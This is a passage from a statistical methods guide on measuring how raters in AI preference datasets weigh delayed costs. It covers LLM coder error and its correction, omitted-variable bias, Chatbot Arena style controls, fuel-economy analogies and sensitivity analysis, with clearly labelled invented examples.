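Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The coders disagree on 10% of the answers. Their 200 labels contain 30 "yes" and 170 "no", and two labels drawn from that pool differ 25.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256, again 0.61. Alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing labels and with ordered scales, where it can give large disagreements about delay more weight than small ones. It therefore suits the severity and delay fields better than kappa.

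Neither statistic shows whether the coders are right, because coders can agree on a wrong forecast. Agreement between repeated runs of one language model is even weaker evidence. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, notes that agreement between runs on the same prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check constructed science answers against checklists with known correct labels. The model marked as present 10.4% of the points that were missing, but marked as missing only 0.1% of those that were present. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.52 for both the model's labels and the error-free ones, so it did not detect the model's mistakes. If a coder with a similar bias towards finding things that are absent keeps reporting the same nonexistent costs, its runs will agree.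 *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar case, in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

Good agreement between people does not show that a language model's labels are reliable either. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found no significant correlation across 37 labelling tasks between how well people agreed on a task and how often a language model's labels led to a wrong conclusion.

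To measure coder error, a researcher needs reference codes, which in practice come from experts. The experts are forecasting too, so they are worth testing on similar advice that they have not seen and whose consequences are already known. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten of the costs to which they give a 10% probability will have occurred. Without such a test, the corrections described below can only recover the discount the researcher would have found if experts had coded everything.

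### How unreliable codes look like discounting

Statisticians call the shrinking effect of random coding errors attenuation. It happens because some pairs that the coder marks as different in cost are really the same, and in those pairs the supposed difference has no effect on the votes. Yang, Adomavicius and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, give the standard formula for a linear regression with one variable:

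estimated b = true b × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true costs and E is the variance of the coder's errors. The reliability of the codes is V/(V + E), the share of their variance that reflects real differences in cost.

Suppose that raters do not discount at all, so b₀ and b₃₀ are both 0.80, and that the codes have a reliability of 0.9 for immediate costs and 0.5 for costs after 30 days. The estimates are then 0.72 and 0.40, so the estimated D is 0.56 instead of 1, and raters appear to discount a cost 30 days away by almost half. If the true D were 0.60, the estimate would be 0.33.

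Attenuation exaggerates the main finding in a study of discounting, although researchers often treat it as a safe kind of error because it makes them understate an effect.

A reliability of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic, because the model uses the difference between two answers. Costs that the answers share cancel out, but the coder's separate errors about them do not. If single answers have a reliability of 0.8 and the true delayed costs of paired answers correlate at 0.75, the reliability of the difference is

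0.8 × (1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.5

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare siblings to remove the influence of family background. *Associations of parental age with health and social factors in adult offspring* notes that measurement error attenuates estimates more in these comparisons than in ordinary ones. In the simulations in *Familial confounding or measurement error*, error in measuring the exposure could by itself make a real effect look like the result of family background.

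If the reliabilities are known, the researcher can divide the estimates by them, and 0.72/0.9 and 0.40/0.5 both give 0.80. The correlation between two coders' scores is a fair estimate of reliability when their errors are independent. Two runs of one model might correlate at 0.95 because they share most of their errors, and dividing by 0.95 would raise b₃₀ only from 0.40 to 0.42.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

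With yes-or-no labels, coding errors can distort the discounting estimate even if the coder is equally accurate at every delay, because the distortion also depends on how common the cost is.

Suppose that, at every delay, a coder detects 80% of the costs that are present (the sensitivity) and marks 95% of the answers without a cost as having none (the specificity). Immediate costs are present in 30% of answers and delayed costs in 5%. The table shows the results for 2,000 invented answers.

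| | Immediate cost | Delayed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that have the cost | 600 | 100 |
| Correct "yes" labels | 480 | 80 |
| False "yes" labels | 70 | 95 |
| Share of "yes" labels that are right | 87.3% | 45.7% |
| Share of "no" labels that are right | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| Share of the effect that remains | 0.79 | 0.45 |

More than half of the reported delayed costs are imaginary, simply because there are so many answers without one for the coder to get wrong. The last row follows from a formula that Yang and colleagues give for yes-or-no variables:

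estimated b = true b × (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1)

The positive predictive value is the share of "yes" labels that are right, and the negative predictive value is the same share for "no" labels. The ratio of the remaining effects is again about 0.56, even though there is no discounting and the coder is equally good at recognizing both kinds of cost. Overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, since the coder labels about 94% of answers correctly for delayed costs and only 91% for immediate ones. A figure like the 92% agreement in the sycophancy study is therefore not enough to judge whether a discount is sound.

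Raising the specificity helps most when costs are rare. With specificity at 99% and sensitivity still at 80%, the remaining effects would be 0.89 and 0.80, and the ratio would rise to 0.90. Coders of delayed costs should therefore be slow to say "yes". For instance, they could be required to name the chain of events that leads to the cost.

Both formulas assume that the coder's errors are unrelated to the vote once the true costs are known. They are also linear approximations, and the Bradley-Terry model is not linear. Yang and colleagues simulated a coder with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for something present in 30% of cases. The coefficient fell by 47% in a linear regression, as the formula predicts, but by 62% in a logit model. The coefficient on another variable, measured without error, fell by 15% in the logit model. The approximation works better for small effects, and the simulated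 effects were much larger than 0.80, but a researcher should still run a simulation that matches the actual data.

Systematic errors can also inflate a coefficient. When Yang and colleagues halved the true values and added a constant and a little random error, the coefficient nearly doubled. With more random error, the two biases almost cancelled, and the coefficient was within 3% of the right value by luck. A coder who understates delayed harms and also codes them erratically could produce a believable D in the same way.

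### When the coder likes what the raters like

Hiding the vote stops a coder from copying it, but a language model may still be biased toward the answers raters chose, since developers train models on similar choices. If that bias leads the model to understate those answers' costs, its errors are correlated with the vote, a problem statisticians call differential error.

For example, suppose the two answers in some pairs have equal delayed costs, and raters choose the clearer answer 70% of the time. A language model biased toward clear writing codes the clearer answer as one unit less costly in 60% of pairs and one unit more costly in the other 40%. The answer with the lower coded cost then wins 54% of the votes (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). If the regression doesn't include clarity, the coefficient on the coded cost difference is 0.16, even though the true costs are equal. Adding 0.16 to a true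 b₃₀ of 0.48 would raise D from 0.60 to 0.80, making the estimated discounting half its true size. If the model's bias affects immediate costs instead, b₀ grows and the raters look less patient.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that even a small differential error can bias a regression. The paper compares human toxicity labels for 448,000 news comments with labels from Perspective, an automated classifier from Google's parent company. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. Although that correlation was only 0.12, regressions on Perspective's labels missed one relationship found with the human labels and produced another that was not there.

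Tests of language models as judges suggest several ways in which liking could affect cost codes:

- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured a halo effect in essay grading, the tendency of scores for separate traits to rise and fall together beyond what the essays justify. The average correlation was 0.26, but it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 between models.
- Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that four families of open models favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In 55% of pairs, the verdict reversed when the two answers swapped places.
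- *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that cues of prestige moved a model's labels by 12 to 13 points.

Removing model names will not fully prevent favouritism, because a model can respond to familiar phrasing. It is safer to use a coder from a model family that wrote neither answer, and to repeat the coding with the answers in the opposite order. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to have a model judge one criterion at a time, which limits halo effects. For the coding sheet, this means separate requests for severity, probability and delay. Another model could also reduce each answer to a plain list of the steps it recommends, so that the coder never sees the style that may have won the vote.

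### How often language-model labels mislead

Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test of how such errors affect research conclusions. They took tasks from 21 datasets, such as judging whether a political text is left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

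| Model | Wrong conclusion | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |

The "wrong conclusion" column weights cases with and without a real effect equally. The last column covers only cases where the model's labels led to the right conclusion. It is the most worrying column for a study of discounting, which needs the sizes of two effects as well as their signs. Even with GPT-4o, the estimate was within 10% of the true size for only 2.7% of correctly detected effects.

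Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 93% did so half the time. Whether the prompt was short or detailed explained almost none of the variation in this risk. Yet a researcher who picked among models and prompts after seeing the results could have found a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed.

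The models date from 2024 and 2025, and those available in late 2026 are much more capable, so the rates are probably lower now. The percentages also do not carry over directly because Baumann and colleagues used the labels as the outcome of each regression, whereas a discount study uses them as explanatory variables. Forecasting a cost eight months ahead is harder than most of their tasks, which were only about what a text said.

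### Correcting the estimate with an expert sample

The most dependable corrections start with experts recoding a random sample of the data. Suppose a language model has coded all 50,000 comparisons in the invented example, and the budget allows experts to recode 1,000. A simple random sample would contain only about 10 trade-off pairs. The screen described earlier flagged 5,000 comparisons, which included 400 of the 500 trade-off pairs. If the researcher draws 800 comparisons from the flagged group and 200 from the other 45,000, the sample will contain about 64 trade-off pairs. The researcher must draw at random within each group, so that every comparison has a known chance of selection above zero, here 16% in the flagged group and 0.44% in the other. The experts should see neither the votes nor the model's codes.

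The researcher then compares the two sets of codes separately for each delay and for winning and losing answers. If the model misses 20% of delayed costs in losing answers but 40% in winning ones, its errors are probably related to the vote, and the attenuation formulas no longer apply. The researcher can use the coders' confidence scores to check whether the errors are concentrated in the rows marked as guesses.

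The simplest correction to calculate is the "predict-then-debias" estimator described by Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*. It takes three regressions, with weights where the chances of selection differ:

corrected b = b(model codes, remaining data) + b(expert codes, sample) − b(model codes, sample)

The last two terms use the same comparisons, so their difference shows how much the model's codes change the coefficient. The figures below are invented.

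| | b₀ | b₃₀ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model codes, other 49,000 comparisons | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Expert codes, sample of 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Model codes, same sample | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Corrected | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

To get a 95% interval for D, the researcher draws many random samples of the comparisons with replacement, repeats the whole calculation on each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Comparisons by the same rater or from the same conversation should stay together when sampled. In a test on house prices, Kluger and colleagues had accurate measurements for 1,500 of 40,000 places and predictions from satellite images for the others. Estimates using the uncorrected predictions consistently overstated the effect of night-time lighting. The corrected estimates were close to the truth on average and varied less than estimates from the 1,500 places alone.

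Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the correction comparison by comparison. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the coefficients at which the contributions of all comparisons add up to zero. A comparison's contribution to b₃₀ is the difference in delayed cost, with its sign reversed, multiplied by the gap between the actual vote and the predicted probability. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, write the DSL version as

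contribution = M + (R / ρ) × (X − M)

M is the contribution calculated from predicted codes, X is the contribution calculated from expert codes, R is 1 if experts coded the comparison and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the probability that the comparison was selected for expert coding. The predicted codes can come from a second model trained on the expert sample to improve the language model's codes.

Suppose the rater chose the trial key in the pair where it expires after 30 days. If the predicted codes miss the expiry, M is 0. The experts enter a difference of two units, and the model with coefficients of 0.80 and 0.48 gives the trial key a 46% chance of being chosen, so X is −2 × (1 − 0.46), or −1.08. The comparison had a 16% chance of selection, so it contributes −1.08/0.16, or −6.75, because it also represents similar comparisons that no expert saw. On average, these corrections remove the language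 model's errors whatever their cause, including errors related to the vote.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), combines predictions and expert labels in much the same way. In each of its demonstrations on real data, the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. Kluger and colleagues warn that a later version, PPI++, can break down when the predicted variable is used to explain the outcome, as coded costs are used to explain votes. DSL or predict-then-debias is therefore safer here. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates free software for both DSL and prediction-powered inference. With any method, the researcher should keep the language model's stated probabilities instead of rounding them to "yes" or "no", since *Beyond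 Hard Labels* (2026) shows that this can affect the corrected estimate's precision.

None of these methods adds information that the experts did not supply. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, corrections such as DSL reduced false effects but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points, compared with simply mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Kluger and colleagues prove that their intervals are no wider than those from expert codes alone, but this result depends on tuning the weight given to the predictions and does not guarantee a large gain.

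For the invented dataset, 64 trade-off pairs are too few to estimate b₃₀ precisely. By the earlier calculation, they would give a standard error of about 0.25 on their own, so an estimate of 0.80 would have an interval from about 0.3 to 1.3. If experts coded all 5,000 flagged comparisons, the 400 trade-off pairs would cut the standard error to about 0.10. The language model would then be useful mainly for screening, and the estimate would apply only to flagged requests.

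### Working without experts, and repeating the analysis

A researcher who cannot afford experts can combine several imperfect coders, but taking a majority vote between them and treating the result as correct does not remove the bias. Egami and Shin propose a method for three or more coders that infers each coder's error rates from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. It then replaces each label with an adjusted value:

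adjusted label = (label − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the coder with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a "yes" becomes 0.95/0.75, or 1.27, and a "no" becomes −0.07. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average 1 for answers that have the cost and 0 for answers that do not. The full method multiplies adjusted labels from different coders, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated error rates.

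This works only if the coders' errors are independent given the true label, the vote and measured features of the text. Egami and Shin cite evidence that language models make correlated errors. Using different model families and prompts helps, but three models trained on similar text may all greatly overestimate how often stored passwords leak, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence that the wrong label is correct.

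Simulation-extrapolation, which Yang and colleagues recommend, needs only an estimate of the size of the coding error. The researcher adds more error to the codes and measures how much the coefficient shrinks. If b₃₀ is 0.40 with the original error, 0.27 with twice the error variance and 0.20 with three times, extending the curve through these points to zero error gives 0.80. Like the attenuation formulas, this method assumes that the errors are unrelated to the vote.

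Whichever correction they use, researchers should repeat the analysis with different coders and prompts. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the list of models and prompts in advance and reporting the results for all of them. Three models with four prompts each would give twelve estimates of D. If these ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, researchers could not put much trust in any one of them. A narrow range is less informative, because all twelve combinations of model and prompt could code delayed costs less reliably than immediate ones and produce the same false discount. The corrected estimates should lie closer together than the uncorrected ones, since each correction is meant to recover the result that expert codes would give.

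A simulation can show how much of the estimated discount comes from the coding. The researcher simulates votes on the expert-coded comparisons by raters who do not discount, so their true D is 1, and then estimates D from those votes using the language model's codes. If the estimate is 0.60 for the simulated raters and 0.58 for the real ones, the uncorrected estimate is no evidence of discounting.

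## Dealing with omitted variables

The estimated discount can be wrong even if every cost is coded perfectly. If answers with delayed costs also tend to be more direct, and raters like directness, part of that liking will show up in the estimate as indifference to the cost. Directness is then an omitted variable, because it affects the vote and is correlated with the coded cost but is missing from the model.

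### What a comparison cancels

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the topic, the difficulty of the request and the rater's general opinion of AI cancel out if they add the same amount to both scores.

Differences between the answers remain. The careful import script may be longer than the quick one, more polite, less direct or more likely to run correctly. Effects that vary with the prompt or the rater also remain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people value more in a summary than in creative writing. The type of task therefore affects the vote by changing how much a difference in length matters. Similarly, being in a hurry adds nothing to either script's score by itself, but a rater in a hurry may care more about directness.

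### The size and direction of the bias

In a linear regression, the bias from one omitted variable is the product of two numbers:

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted variable on the vote) × (change in the omitted variable per unit of delayed cost)

Suppose raters do not discount, so one unit of cost lowers the log-odds of choosing an answer by 0.80 whether the cost falls today or in 30 days. Suppose also that the researcher correctly estimates the effect of an immediate cost. The table shows how two hypothetical omitted variables, directness (on a coder's scale) and length (in hundreds of words), would change the estimated effect of the delayed cost.

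| Omitted variable | Effect on the vote, per unit | Change per unit of delayed cost | Bias | Estimated effect | Implied D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Directness | +0.60 | +0.5 | +0.30 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| Length | +0.50 | −0.6 | −0.30 | −1.10 | 1.38 |

If costly answers are more direct and raters like directness, raters who do not discount seem to discount a cost a month away by more than a third. If costly answers are shorter and raters like length, the same raters seem to care more about a cost next month than about the same cost today.

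When both patterns are present and directness and length are otherwise unrelated, the two biases happen to cancel and the estimate is correct. Adding a sensible control can then make it worse. If a researcher controls for length but not directness, the estimate moves from the correct value of −0.80 to −0.50.

The bias can affect immediate costs too. Suppose directness moves both effects 0.30 towards zero, so the immediate effect falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the true D is 1, the delayed effect also falls to 0.50, and the estimate is still 1. But if the true D is 0.60, the delayed effect falls from 0.48 to 0.18, and the estimate becomes 0.18/0.50, or 0.36. An omitted variable leaves D unchanged only if it changes both coefficients by the same proportion.

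The formula is only approximate for the Bradley-Terry model, where omitting a variable unrelated to cost also shrinks the coefficients. They shrink by roughly the same proportion, so D hardly changes.

### Three causal assumptions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three assumptions that together allow a researcher to interpret a pattern in the votes as causal. Consistency means that the recorded vote is the one the rater would give to that prompt and pair of answers. Unconfoundedness means that the prompts and answers a rater sees are unrelated to how that rater would vote. Overlap, which also came up in the choice of dataset, means that every relevant combination of features can appear. Here it has to hold for each kind of rater as well as for the whole dataset.

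Unconfoundedness can easily fail when raters write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A model that ignores expertise would overestimate how much an ordinary user likes jargon.

Delayed costs raise the same problem when different people judge delayed and immediate costs. Suppose experienced programmers ask about software that will run for years, so their pairs differ mainly in delayed costs. Beginners ask for quick fixes, so their pairs differ mainly in whether the code fails at once. Neither group discounts, but the programmers give every cost a weight of 1.20 per unit, while the beginners give it 0.60. If the programmers cast 80% of the votes on delayed costs and 20% of the votes on immediate costs, b₃₀ is about 1.08 and b₀ is about 0.72. The estimated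 D is then 1.50, although it is 1 in both groups.

The remedy is to estimate D separately for programmers and beginners, but the public datasets do not record expertise, so an annotator would have to guess it from the prompt. Community Alignment helps somewhat with the prompts that at least ten people judged, because at most one of those people can have written each prompt.

Accurate predictions do not show that the assumptions hold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated votes between answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, based on how truthful each answer was and how well it followed instructions. They trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly these two qualities were correlated. As the correlation in the training pairs rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new pairs barely fell, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs in which the two qualities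 were negatively correlated, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

### How Arena controls for style and tone

The best-documented controls for public preference data come from Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site separated a model's writing style from the rest of its appeal. The usual regression estimates one score per model. LMSYS added four features of the answers: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap (tokens are words or parts of words) counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

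| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

One unit of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. By the omitted-variable bias formula, one unit of extra lists goes with about a third of a unit of extra length. Leaving out the formatting features changed the length coefficient by only 7%. Omitting a variable with a strong effect can therefore create a bias larger than the effect of a weak variable. Delayed costs will probably have a weak effect on votes, because raters can see them much less easily than length.

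The controls also changed the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which Gemini sorted into five categories. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. Emojis hardly mattered. Without length and formatting in the model, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042.

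The effect of tone also seems to depend on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A single tone coefficient cannot describe both those users and people who want help with a script.

Arena keeps adding controls to its regression. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a feature for each bias.

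A researcher could add coded costs to the same regression, but its controls do not include immediate correctness. LMSYS warns that unobserved features, such as a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better, may still bias the results. For code, the researcher can measure some of the omitted quality by running both import scripts on a sample spreadsheet and recording whether each one works.

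### When a control removes part of the effect

Whether to control for length depends on why the answers differ in length. If one model generally writes more than another, length is a confounder, and omitting it biases the estimate. But the careful import script may be longer because it explains that anyone who receives the file could read a stored password. If that explanation persuades raters to choose the script, length is a mediator, a step through which the delayed cost affects the vote. Holding length constant then removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

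Suppose the true effect of a delayed cost is −0.80, and 0.30 of this comes from raters who learned about the risk from the longer answer. If length is closely correlated with the explanation, controlling for it leaves −0.50 and a false D of 0.63. In the earlier example, where raters liked length for its own sake, the same control moved the estimate from −1.10 to the correct −0.80. The estimate moves 0.30 towards zero in both cases, so the researcher cannot tell from the size of the change whether the control helped, and has to read a sample of the answers to find out what the extra words are about.

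*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) deliberately removes the part of a model's effect on its win rate that comes through answer length. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares other models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model. When the baseline model was told to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9%, and when it was told to be detailed, the rate was 64.3%. Dubois et al. fitted a regression with a term for length, then set that term to zero to predict the win rate if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6% and raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

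That adjustment suits a benchmark that developers could game by making their models wordier. It is riskier when longer answers contain something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of removing length bias from reward models each lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A similar problem arises in *MedArena* (2026), an analysis of clinicians' votes on medical answers, which controls for whether an answer contains citations. A doctor may simply like how citations look, or may value them because checking a source can prevent a later mistake.

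For the import scripts, a coder could count words about the delayed cost or how to avoid it separately from all other words. The main model would control only for the count of other words. The researcher should also report D with no control for length and with a control for total length, since the coder's split will sometimes be debatable.

### What car buyers do with future fuel costs

Economists have spent decades on a similar problem with cars. They try to estimate how much less people will pay for a car that costs more to run, as Hausman did with air conditioners. But efficient cars also tend to differ from inefficient ones in size, power and quality, so someone who buys an inefficient car may want the power and still care about fuel costs. *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?* accounts for the link between fuel economy and performance, and finds that buyers value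 performance highly and undervalue fuel savings.

Recent studies try to remove such differences by comparing the prices of nearly identical cars. They report how much a car's price falls when its expected lifetime fuel costs, discounted at an ordinary interest rate, rise by a dollar. If the price falls by the full dollar, buyers discount fuel costs no more heavily than at that rate. *Consumer Valuation of Fuel Economy* (Klemick, Kopits and Wolverton, 2019) reviews three of these studies, by Allcott and Wozny, by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, and by Sallee, West and Fan. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2021) uses a different design and finds a much smaller response.

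| Study | Comparison | Interest rate | Fall in price per dollar of fuel costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillingham and colleagues | New cars of the same model, before and after a corrected fuel rating | 4% | 16–39 cents |
| Allcott and Wozny | Used cars of the same type, as petrol prices change | 6% | 72–76 cents |
| Busse and colleagues | Used cars of the same type, as petrol prices change | 6% | 62–100 cents |
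| Sallee and colleagues | Used cars of the same type in the same month, with different mileages, as petrol prices change | 5% | 101 cents |

Allcott and Wozny's method relies on petrol price rises adding more to the running costs of inefficient cars than efficient ones. They gave each type of car its own constant to account for its size, power and any other fixed quality. They then measured how much the prices of inefficient cars fell relative to those of efficient cars when petrol became more expensive. Klemick and colleagues put the result at 76 cents, and Gillingham and colleagues put it at 72.

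Sallee and colleagues compared cars of the same type that were sold in the same month but had different mileages, so even a sudden change in a model's popularity cancels out of the comparison. A car that has been driven 50,000 miles has more driving left than one that has been driven 60,000, so a rise in petrol prices should reduce its price by more.

Gillingham and colleagues used a natural experiment in which fuel-economy labels changed while the cars stayed the same. In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. The 2019 working-paper version of their study compares the affected models with others, allowing for monthly changes in the prices of each make and class of car. Prices of the affected models fell by 1.2%, or $294 on average, far less than the extra fuel would cost.

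All these estimates depend on assumptions about future fuel costs. Allcott and Wozny's figure of 76 cents assumes that buyers expected petrol prices to follow the oil futures market. It falls to 55 cents if buyers expected the current price to last. Sallee and colleagues' figure rises from 101 to 142 cents if the interest rate is 10%, because a higher rate lowers the present value of the fuel costs that the price change is measured against. Gillingham and colleagues say that their estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 cents under a wide enough range of assumptions, but that it almost always stays below 50 cents under those they consider reasonable.

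More data would not settle the disagreement. Allcott and Wozny had about 932,000 observations, and Sallee and colleagues had about 1.43 million. Klemick and colleagues note that the standard errors in these studies are quite small. Similarly, a researcher with 50,000 comparisons could report a narrow interval for D and still get a contradictory estimate from another equally reasonable design.

The studies may also be measuring different things. Petrol prices and official ratings both affect expected fuel costs, but buyers may follow one more closely than the other. Buyers of new Hyundais may differ from dealers at a used-car auction. The period over which fuel costs are counted also matters. Ankey and Leard (2021), in *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Cost Savings?*, studied leased cars. According to Resources for the Future's *Car Consumers Undervalue Fuel Cost Savings, Valuing Present Costs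 Over Future Gains*, people who lease a car fully value the fuel costs during their lease. But over the car's whole life, a dollar of fuel savings is worth only about 29 cents to lessees and buyers alike.

Gillingham and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arises because some studies divide the average change in price by the average change in fuel costs, which can differ from the average of the individual ratios. When Gillingham and colleagues did the same with their own data, their highest estimates rose to about a dollar. D has this problem too. Suppose half the raters have a b₀ of 1.20 and a D of 1, and the other half have a b₀ of 0.40 and a D of 0.20. Their average D is 0.60, but dividing the average b₃₀ of 0.64 by the average b₀ of 0.80 gives 0.80, because this method gives more weight to raters who react more strongly to costs.

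A preference dataset with dated votes might contain natural experiments. For example, the announcement of a serious flaw in a popular software library suddenly raises the delayed cost of using it, while answers that recommend it read the same as before. The researcher could check whether the win rate of those answers falls relative to that of answers recommending similar libraries. Few comparisons would involve any one library, and many raters would not have heard the news, so this check could support a discount estimated from the whole dataset but not replace it.

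### Model and rater effects

If a dataset names the models, the researcher can give each one its own coefficient, as Arena does. The coefficient absorbs the model's general popularity, so D depends on how a model's results change between prompts where its answer has a delayed cost and prompts where it doesn't. If one model stores passwords in every script and the others never do, this comparison is impossible for passwords, and b₃₀ becomes very imprecise. HH-RLHF can still be used without model names, but the researcher has to rely more on measured features such as length and tone.

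Adding a constant for each rater would have no effect, because it cancels when two responses judged by the same rater are compared. To allow for differences between raters, the model has to let the weights on cost and directness vary from person to person. Datasets usually have too few comparisons per rater for this. Community Alignment has about 65 per annotator, so if 1% were trade-off pairs, as in the invented dataset, most annotators would have one or none. It is more realistic to estimate weights for groups, such as annotators in one country or people who often ask about code.

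Written reasons can help separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns from comparisons in which the preferred box is always both large and red. A note saying that the person wanted the large box shows which feature mattered, which the votes alone cannot do. Similarly, if the safer script is always less direct, an annotator's comment that the more direct one was "easier to run" would suggest that directness influenced the choice. People do not always know or state their reasons, so the comments are better used as a check than as another variable in the regression.

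### Placebo features and edited pairs

A placebo feature is one that should have no effect on the votes if the model includes everything important. An example is a later cost that nobody could have foreseen, such as the unexpected closure of a free service that an answer recommended. The closure could not have influenced the raters, so its coefficient should be close to zero. If it is −0.20, answers recommending services that later closed probably share some other feature that raters dislike, and the estimate for foreseeable costs may have the same bias. A coefficient near zero is evidence against this bias only if the placebo tends to occur with the same omitted variables as the real costs.

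A more direct test would be to take 50 old pairs, rewrite one answer in each so that the two answers differ only in delayed cost, and ask new raters to choose. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used such matched pairs to check a regression of language models' preferences among numbers and names. The regression's predictions correlated with the results at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. Numbers and names have far fewer features than a page of advice, so a regression on AI answers will probably predict less accurately.

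### How strong an omitted variable would have to be

No check can rule out every omitted variable, but a sensitivity analysis can show how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Oster's 2019 method calculates delta, which is how strong the omitted variables would have to be, relative to the measured controls, to reduce the effect to zero. The calculation is based on how far the estimate moves, and how much better the model fits, when the researcher adds those controls. A large delta can be falsely reassuring, because much weaker omitted variables may be enough to reverse the effect's sign.

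Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, express the bias through two shares of variance. The first, V, is the share of the remaining variation in the votes that the omitted variable explains, and the second, C, is its share of the remaining variation in the coded cost. In a linear regression, the largest possible bias is

bias = (s_vote / s_cost) × √(V × C / (1 − C))

Here s_vote and s_cost are the standard deviations of the votes and the coded cost that the other variables leave unexplained.

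To apply it to the invented dataset, the researcher must convert log-odds to probabilities. When votes are close to even, dividing a log-odds coefficient by four gives the approximate change in the win rate. The coefficients of 0.80 and 0.48 become 20 and 12 percentage points per unit of cost, and D is still 0.60. If the 2,000 comparisons that differ in delayed cost each differ by one unit, s_vote is about 0.5 and s_cost is about 1.

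A study of discounting should ask what would bring D to 1, because that is where the discounting disappears. The delayed effect would have to rise from 12 to 20 points, a bias of 0.08. If V and C are equal, they would both have to be about 15%:

0.5 × √(0.15 × 0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.08

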